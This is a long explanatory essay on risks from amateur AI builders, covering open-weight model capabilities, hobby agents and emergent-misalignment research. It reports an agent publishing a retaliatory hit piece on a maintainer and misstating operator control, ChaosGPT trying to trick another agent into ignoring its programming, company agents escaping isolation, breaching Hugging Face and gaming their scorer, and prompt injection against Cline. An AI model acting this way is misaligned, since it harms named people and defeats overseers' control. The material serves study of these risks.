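The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which made a somewhat larger model 11% faster to train. Kahn (2026) points out in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that this wasn't quite an AI improving itself. The agent was a commercial model such as Claude, and it was tuning a much smaller one, so its improvements to the small model didn't make it any better at research.

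The small model's gains may not carry over to large ones either. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, thinks it plausible that agents can solve textbook problems in AI training but not improve the leading companies' highly optimised methods. In an experiment by the company Prime Intellect, agents tried to train another small model in as few steps as possible. They were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed people's published results to keep improving.

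A public contest to train the same kind of small model quickly suggests that a builder can still make large gains with borrowed ideas. By March 2026, contestants had made training 31 times faster. METR (2026) analyzed their records and attributed a factor of 6.7 to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to adapted ideas and only 1.6 to new inventions. (The factors multiply, and their product differs slightly from 31 because of rounding.) An amateur can get most of these gains without inventing anything, but the leading companies can read the same papers.

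In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They derive the condition for this in each of their models, and distinguish it from the feedback loops AI has had for a long time, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs.

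A self-improvement loop can also slow to a stop, as Yudkowsky's seed AI would have done below its Transcend Point. A developer with one graphics card can't restart it by buying more chips or hiring more researchers, as a company can, so he depends more on the loop sustaining itself. Karpathy's experiment doesn't show whether a home-built system could sustain such a loop, because the agent doing the research never improved.

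### Running someone else's model

Most of these obstacles disappear if the developer only wants to run a strong model. The company that made the model has already paid for the computing power to train it, and anyone can download it if it is open-weight.

In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Larger open-weight models trail the best models by less. Epoch AI first put their average lag at three months, and in May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months. The lag varies with the task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

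In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The best open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

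AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on such a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost only $1.19 but didn't get as far. It occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking, and against assuming that open-weight models would match the large jumps two closed models made in April. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The figure of four to seven months therefore comes from one summer and may not last.

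Some large models also run very slowly at home. Willison (2026) describes a large Qwen model that took up 209 gigabytes on disk and produced 4.36 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, a million tokens take about 64 hours, and AISI allowed up to 100 million in each attempt on a network. Most developers would rent a machine or pay a company to run the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given test performance has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. If that continued, an $85 attempt would cost between $8.50 and $17 a year later.

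One person can't build a leading model but can get something close to one a few months later, and can fine-tune an open-weight model at home. Unlike Anura's would-be bomb-maker, who couldn't get plutonium, an AI developer can download the most expensive ingredient, the trained weights.

This doesn't make him capable of destroying the world. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in November 2026, including the two that led its capability index, and none met the standard it sets for employees. An amateur using someone else's model could more plausibly break into computers or help somebody else do so. He probably has a very small chance of causing a disaster today, but other people are also trying to build goal-driven AI.

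### Many small chances

Suppose N developers each have a chance p of causing a disaster, and their chances are independent. Each avoids it with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in 1,000, the chance is 9.5% for 100 developers and 63% for 1,000. To keep the total below 1% for 1,000 developers, each would have to reduce his chance to about one in 100,000. Each developer may think a risk of one in 1,000 is acceptable for a promising project.

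The developers aren't independent, because many of them use the same few models and read the same instructions. Suppose all 1,000 developers run a model that has one chance in 1,000 of containing a flaw that causes a disaster for everyone who runs it, and that there is no other danger. The chance of at least one disaster is then 0.1%, however many people run the model, but if the flaw is there, all 1,000 have a disaster at once. The expected number of disasters is one, the same as if each developer had a separate one-in-1,000 risk. The shared flaw is far less dangerous than 1,000 independent risks if a single disaster would end the human race, but it may be worse if people could recover from one disaster but not from 1,000 at the same time.

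Our uncertainty about p also applies to all developers at once. Perhaps there is a 90% chance that no amateur can cause a disaster with today's tools, and a 10% chance that each has a one in 100 risk of causing one. The average risk per developer is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one disaster among 1,000 developers is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if each were known to have a one in 1,000 risk. Adding more developers barely raises it, because there is still a 90% chance that none of them can cause a disaster.

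The formula is a poor forecast because nobody knows p. But it does show that amateurs may not be safe as a group even if each one is very unlikely to cause a disaster. The value of p also changes as open-weight models improve, so a developer who was harmless with last year's model may not be harmless with this year's.

### The most optimistic judge

The formula treats disasters as random accidents, but builders also choose whether to go ahead. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone, and each acts on his own judgement, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for the whole group.

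Suppose a project would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer independently estimates that value. The estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. No developer is reckless, and each goes ahead only if his estimate is above zero. One developer alone has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one does so is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

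Bostrom and his co-authors suggested that people in this position discuss the decision with the others, defer to the group, or allow for the possibility that they are its most optimistic member. In the example, ten developers who couldn't talk to each other could bring the group's chance of a mistake back to 16% if each acted only on an estimate above about 1.1, instead of above zero. A developer who finds that many able people could have built his system and chose not to has reason to ask what they knew.

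The young Yudkowsky fits this pattern. Bostrom and other members of his mailing list saw a danger that he dismissed, but their caution couldn't have stopped him if he had been able to build the AI. His case also shows a limit to the curse, since the most optimistic person may lack the ability to act. Open-weight models weaken that protection and make mistakes harder to correct, because a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall downloaded copies.

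People can also use this reasoning to excuse too much caution. If every developer needed everyone else's consent, one pessimist could block a useful project, and Bostrom and his co-authors recognised that such a rule can go wrong in the same way. Their advice makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, so a developer doesn't need everyone's consent to train nanochat on a rented machine.

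### Stronger systems in careful hands

Companies and governments would have stronger AIs than an amateur's rogue AI. Those AIs could find weaknesses in its targets before it did, detect its attacks and help people shut it down. If such defences stopped 99% of the disasters that amateurs would otherwise cause, a p of one in 1,000 would fall to one in 100,000. For 1,000 independent developers, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 63% to 1%.

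AISI similarly sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as giving defenders who have the strongest closed models some time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how fast they can act. If a closed model finds a flaw in a common program, and each month the owners of 10% of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix, 66% are still vulnerable after four months and 48% after seven. Defenders would do better to fix computers in hospitals and power stations first, but even with the stronger AI, they can't make owners install the fix.

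This reply is reasonable for a weak system that needs a long time to do serious damage. It is less reassuring when an attack is quick, or when an attacker needs to succeed only once and defenders therefore have to stop every attempt.

The defenders' own AI also has to be safe. If a company relies on a stronger AI to contain a weaker one, the stronger AI has to pursue a good goal or at least stay under control, so somebody still has to solve enough of the Friendly AI problem. Even careful organisations make mistakes. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, but got no private data.

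### Laws that begin at a certain size

The main laws on advanced AI target the companies that train the largest models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

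At nanochat's price, 10²⁵ operations cost $25 million and 10²⁶ cost $250 million, so these thresholds exclude practically everyone who trains a model at home. That is reasonable as far as training goes, because it would be pointless to require a safety plan for a chatbot that makes errors as basic as identifying itself as a vet.

The thresholds work less well for a developer who uses someone else's model. DeepSeek-V3.2 took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half the European threshold. Yet it scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index and almost as high as Grok 4, which took over 100 times as many operations. As training methods improve, models can become more capable without crossing a fixed threshold. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, not on someone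 who only runs it at home.

Fine-tuning rarely brings him within the rules either. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that much computing power would cost about $3.5 million at nanochat's price. Laws against hacking and fraud still apply to him, but they don't require him to test his system before he switches it on.

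## Hobby agents built on borrowed models, from ChaosGPT to OpenClaw

A model on a home computer does nothing until somebody sends it a message. A developer can make it act by adding an agent program, which runs the model in a loop with a goal, a memory and tools. The developer then has a goal-driven AI without having invented any part of it. Its behaviour depends partly on the training a company gave the model, and partly on what the developer writes for it and connects it to.

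### A goal in plain English

Suppose he types "find the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday". The agent program combines this sentence with notes from earlier sessions and a list of tools, such as a web search, and sends the text to the model. The model replies with a next step, perhaps a command to look up a timetable. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops the program.

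Unlike the cleaning robot's utility function, no part of this loop gives each outcome a number. The model may compare several plans in words, but it may also just write a plausible next step, so it is goal-driven in a looser sense. The vases are less of a problem for such an agent, because a language model told to clean quickly can already predict fairly well how people would feel about a broken one.

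The looser goal is also easier to change. Gandhi judges the pill by his present goal, but an agent program stores its goal as text. The model may rewrite that text, or follow a stray instruction on a web page, without first checking the change against its present goal.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT, a new open-source agent program, gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the instructions also described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user ran the agent, called ChaosGPT, in "continuous" mode, meaning it was meant to keep going until it succeeded, and posted a video of it at work.

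Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes what ChaosGPT did. It planned to find the most destructive weapons available, searched Google for them, and read about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to do more research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to Google. When Vice published the article, ChaosGPT's efforts had produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

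ChaosGPT achieved nothing because it could do very little. It could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents, but it couldn't come up with a better plan than seeking publicity. Its training was only part of the reason it did no harm, because the main program accepted its goals without objecting. According to The Decoder, ChaosGPT itself also ran on GPT-3.5. If so, the same model refused to help in one conversation and planned how to overcome that refusal in another. The surrounding text made the difference, so describing a villain was enough to override the model's reluctance.

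The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to use dangerous weapons. But if somebody later builds AIs that can do severe harm, only one person would need to ask for it. The newsletter called this an example of the unilateralist's curse, although that curse is about well-meaning people who misjudge a project. ChaosGPT's user asked for destruction outright, so the case is also weak evidence about an amateur who wants his AI to be good.

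### OpenClaw and its soul file

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that spread rapidly in early 2026, is meant for useful work. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes it as a set of prompts, a connector to services such as email and calendars, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. Because of the timer, an agent can keep working for days while its owner does something else.

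The prompts are in seven text files, including one for long-term memory and one about the user. Another, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and values. As Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains, the agent reads this file at the start of every session. It can also edit the file, and the default version includes the instruction "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

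When OpenClaw was two months old, Willison noted that it had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He thought this kind of software was the most likely to cause something like the Challenger disaster because of prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions into text that the agent will read.

### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The change replaced one way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one in three places. The agent reported that this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request because the project had reserved the task for human contributors.

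The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. The agent published a roughly 1,100-word post accusing him of hypocrisy and gatekeeping, and linked to it from the closed request. Its log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (2026), has a section headed "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons. The agent later posted an apology, preserved by Longterm Wiki, that begins "I crossed a line", but it left the attack online.

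Shambaugh gave his side in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had set the task aside to teach beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the computer running the code to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair with quotations from him that an AI had made up, and had to retract it.

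### What the operator had set up

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh quoted the statement at length in his fourth post, which is reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. It also had to blog about its work, so that the operator could read about it there instead of receiving messages.

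The operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator wrote "you should act more professional" and left the agent running.

Its SOUL.md contained the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", and an instruction to champion free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information, and included the line "Everything else is fair game". The file had no instruction to be malicious and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things* called it "a very tame configuration".

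The operator had taken some precautions. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept it away from the operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could attack him using only the GitHub access it needed for its job. Cutting off the machine's outside access would have protected him, but it would also have prevented the agent from contributing to matplotlib.

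### Who decided on the attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

His main evidence is the account's GitHub activity, which he analysed in his third post, also in the AI Incident Database. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The long posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. This is strong evidence against a human author, but much weaker evidence against an operator having sent one short message telling the agent to retaliate and let it do the rest.

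The operator denied this, but had an obvious motive to do so and released no logs. The statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say", though this is probably a slip, since denials come immediately before and after it. A hoax would not have been unusual that month. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* found that many of the most popular stories about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were fake. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that estimated 54% of the activity on the site came from people posing as bots. The database's entry, *Incident 1373*, still has "Allegedly" in its title.

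Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who or what wrote the combative lines in its file. Shambaugh noticed that some have human spelling mistakes and others read like a model's prose, and he thinks the operator wrote a few lines and the agent added to them. The operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" had appeared. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site, the operator guessed that the files had drifted after the agent joined Moltbook. A reader there thought this sounded like an excuse, and was surprised that anyone would run such an experiment without tracking changes to the files. Dated daily copies of SOUL.md would have largely settled the question. If the operator's guess is right, this was a small case of what Goertzel called goal drift.

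The attack looks a little like the cleaning robot blocking its switch, since in both cases a person stood between the system and its task. But an agent maximising its number of accepted contributions would have done better to move on to another project. A simpler explanation is that the model acted out the character in its file, a proud programmer with a blog who doesn't back down. The consequences are real either way. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* points out that if an agent pretends to write a program and the program works, it has written the program, and the same reasoning applies to an agent that pretends to attack a named person.

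### Instructions from strangers

Agents can also do harm when neither the owner nor the instructions are at fault. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site, describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had set up an automated process that any GitHub user could trigger by reporting a problem. On 28 January, an attacker submitted a report whose title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker exploited several more weaknesses to get the malicious package into an official update of Cline.

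Cline is a product rather than a hobby project, but a home user's agent also reads emails, web pages and comments by strangers. If it treats their words as instructions, anyone who can write to it can influence its goal. The owner can make this worse by installing add-ons. OpenClaw users share thousands of "skills", bundles of instructions and sometimes code, and Willison warned that a skill could steal the user's cryptocurrency.

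### What comes with the model

An amateur who builds on a commercial model gets abilities and safeguards that the young Yudkowsky and Hibbard would have had to invent. The model can follow ordinary requests and recognize what most people consider harmful, and it usually refuses to help with the worst of it. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, didn't have to define a bug or explain what counts as private.

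It is less clear how far the refusals extend. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to produce such an attack if someone asked for it on their websites. One of his readers objected that nobody would ask for a hit piece; they would ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, and a model might well provide one. In its log, the agent presents the whole attack as a defence of judging code on its merits, which supports the reader's objection. A model can refuse only what it identifies as wrong, and a file in praise of standing firm and speaking freely makes it easier for the model to mistake an attack for a principled reply.

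The company that made the model also hasn't tested the amateur's particular combination of model, instructions, memory and tools. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tests such combinations. It runs six agents of this type with several models through 205 test cases in 13 categories, ranging from gathering information on a target to stealing data and disrupting a business. It tests whole agents because a model that refuses a single unsafe request may still act unsafely once it can plan over many steps, run commands and save its progress.

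A company can also watch how customers use its model and cut them off. MJ Rathbun's operator weakened this protection by switching between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent's caution could also vary with the model in use. If someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company is monitoring how he uses it.

### A company's own agents

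Professional care wasn't enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped isolation during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards and took actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who investigated with METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents spent days working together to trick the program that scored them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

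### Whether borrowed training is enough

An optimist could say that the companies have already solved most of the amateur's problem. Many people were running OpenClaw agents by February 2026, and some must have supervised them as lightly as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Yet the best-known harm was a nasty blog post, followed by an apology. In Yudkowsky's terms, the model came with much of the content of Friendliness, because it could judge many everyday cases correctly without anyone writing rules for them. But the small number of known cases is weak evidence that harm is rare, because few victims can trace an agent to its owner or know as much as Shambaugh does about how these programs work.

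The structure, which makes the AI want to get such cases right, is harder to borrow. MJ Rathbun's training didn't stop it from acting on a file that anyone with access could alter, including the agent itself. Nearly perfect behaviour is also less reassuring in a program that works through the night. An agent that acts every ten minutes takes 354 actions in 59 hours. If each has an independent 99.9% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are is about 70%. Someone who asks a chatbot 354 questions runs the same risk of a bad answer, but can read each answer before acting on it.

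The harm one bad action can do depends on the agent's abilities. ChaosGPT could tweet, MJ Rathbun could research a stranger and publish an attack on him, and OpenAI's agents could break into another company. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a hobby agent's mistakes will become more serious unless its training improves as fast as its abilities. Training may keep up, and the OpenAI case is a poor test of how a carefully trained model behaves under normal conditions because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. Still, the evidence so far fits the more pessimistic view better. Borrowed training has kept the harm small where the model was weak or somebody was watching, but no case here shows it doing so for a strong model that nobody watched.

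MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent at any time by switching off the virtual machine. In a GitHub comment, the agent wrongly argued that an operator could do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went quiet. He suspects that the operator had been too interested in the experiment to end it sooner.

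Checking on the agent more often would probably not have prevented the attack. According to its log, the agent took about two hours to go from submitting the code to publishing the post, so an operator who checked once a day at a random time would have had roughly an 8% chance of catching it in progress. Requiring approval before each post would have worked much better. But the operator, who had set up the blog to avoid receiving messages from the agent, would then have had to read every post.

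## Small fine-tuning jobs that changed a model's whole character

MJ Rathbun's operator could at least have read the file that shaped the agent's behaviour. Fine-tuning an open-weight model changes the numbers inside it, which nobody can read that way. Developers usually fine-tune for something modest, such as better code in one programming language or advice in a particular style. In 2025, researchers found that such training can also change how a model answers questions on unrelated subjects.

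### What fine-tuning changes

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. To fine-tune it, a developer supplies requests with the answers he wants, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, a few examples at a time, to make those answers more probable. The examples don't include his reasons for wanting those answers, and nothing in the basic procedure prevents the model's answers to other requests from changing too.

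Large models have billions of weights, so home developers often train a low-rank adapter instead. It leaves each table of weights W as it was and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + s × B × A,

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and s sets the strength. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. The smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, has a single column for B and a single row for A, which makes 10,000 numbers to train. It can still alter every entry in W, though only in one fixed pattern. Removing the adapter gives the developer his original model back.

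### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends the team's February 2025 preprint, which reported this effect. The researchers hadn't expected it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning or explanation. The original model had rarely written insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

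They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user wrote that she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a killer. Other answers praised Nazi ideas or said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers repeatedly asked the model eight such questions and had an ordinary GPT-4o grade the answers. About 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and much lower for weaker models such as GPT-3.5. An open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, also showed the effect, even in a version without the usual training in following instructions and behaving well.

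Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure answers to the same requests didn't produce it, so training on code was not enough to cause it. In the most informative control, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. The model learned from the same flawed code but didn't start giving harmful answers elsewhere. The researchers therefore suspected that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered more than their content.

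The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only for refusals could easily have concluded that his model was fine. Betley and colleagues also describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so the model hadn't acquired a new objective that it pursued the way the cleaning robot pursues clean rooms. But an agent program can carry out a model's bad suggestions.

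### How easily it could happen by accident

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, June 2025) reports the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, and with adapters as small as rank 1 on a single table of weights. Turner and colleagues trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. One model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), summarises these experiments.

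A careless developer would be more likely to have some bad examples among many good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code they appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Code collected from old forum posts would be very unlikely to reach that level.

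Language models instructed to be wrong had also written most of the bad examples in these experiments. When the OpenAI team used data written by people, it found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So the evidence that ordinary human mistakes can cause broad misalignment is weaker than the headline results suggest. In a more realistic experiment, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

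Fine-tuning on some apparently harmless data can also change a model's behaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated two earlier experiments on a small open-weight model. The model gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in things like art and music, and 4.52% of the time after training on answers with odd scatological themes. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety somewhat. A developer may therefore make a model somewhat less safe without including any answer he would recognise as wrong.

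### One bad character, or several

Like the photographs in the tank story, the 6,000 coding examples fit at least two rules. The model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could learn to be an assistant that harms its users. According to one account, training favours the broader rule because it is the easier change. The model has already learned about malicious characters from human writing, so training only has to make one of them more active, whereas the narrow rule requires an exception for code.

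Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after bad training, then turned these up and down. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The written reasoning of some reasoning models also contained mentions of a "bad boy" persona.

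Later work supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in four open-weight models by turning up single features, which they traced to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant part of a model exists before any harmful training, so it could be a cause rather than just a by-product. On whether the narrow change is harder, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. Such a model might still exist, because they could try only some of the possible schedules.

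An experiment without any training also fits the account. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes putting eight pieces of bad financial advice into a model's prompt. When the prompt presented them as examples of how to answer, 32.4% of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned. When it presented the same text as documents, only 0.7% were. The bad advice had little effect unless it was presented as a pattern for the model to continue.

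Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Changing the format of the training examples between advice and code, while keeping their content, cut the effect by 52.5% on average. When the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference.

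They also compared the internal changes that different bad data produced in the same model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, bad medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. This is strong evidence against a single bad character that takes over in every situation. It is weaker evidence against persona features in general, because a model could learn to play a character mainly in situations that resemble its training, as a man may be a bully at work and gentle at home. There may also be several characters. In OpenAI's tests, models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave people harmful recommendations.

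### Whether the tests exaggerate

The other main explanation is that part of the effect comes from how researchers measure it. When Gupta and colleagues had AI judges score identical answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. Many papers use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers worse in general, and a judge may mistake confused answers for malicious ones. Gupta and colleagues treat their rates of 5.88% and 4.52% as the level that unusual but harmless data can produce, so a slightly higher rate after harmful training would not mean much.

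These criticisms make small differences between papers hard to interpret, but they don't explain away the larger effects. On 168 questions from outside the training subject, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. AI judges also agree well with one another. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared two newer judges with GPT-4o and gives agreement scores of 0.90 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The judges could still share a bias. When Li and colleagues graded 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated at only about 0.60 with their AI judge's.

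Three of the critics later helped build a more careful test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out items on the subject of the training and measured loss of ability separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same requests with good answers, and these controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. They ran each combination only once, so individual results may be unreliable, but confusion or leading questions alone seem unlikely to explain this difference. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways, so a developer who knows only the rate may not know whether to expect insults, lies or dangerous advice.

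### Repair, and what it can hide

OpenAI's researchers took the model they had made misaligned with 6,000 pieces of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples (their summary says a few hundred), the misaligned answers had practically disappeared. Training on good health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the misalignment had come from code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't quite returned to their original level.

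Other researchers have found repair less straightforward. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a model on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair it, and further bad examples no longer had much effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad examples could undo a repair again. They used only one base model, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, but a developer can't assume that 120 examples will always be enough.

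A repaired model may also be harmless only on ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models with questions that resembled their training data. They changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip" for a model that had learned poisonous fish recipes among harmless ones. They asked models trained on insecure code to write their answers as Python code.

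| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for a legitimate reason | near 0% | 7.1% |

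The hidden effect appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data. At that percentage, OpenAI's researchers had seen the toxic persona feature become more active while their tests still showed no misalignment. The last row also shows that the legitimate request used in the original control didn't fully protect GPT-4.1. GPT-4o did much better, at 0.3%.

Further good training removed most of the problem, but the rest is hard to find. A developer who knew exactly which format to use and read 100 answers from the model in the third row would have about a 66% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

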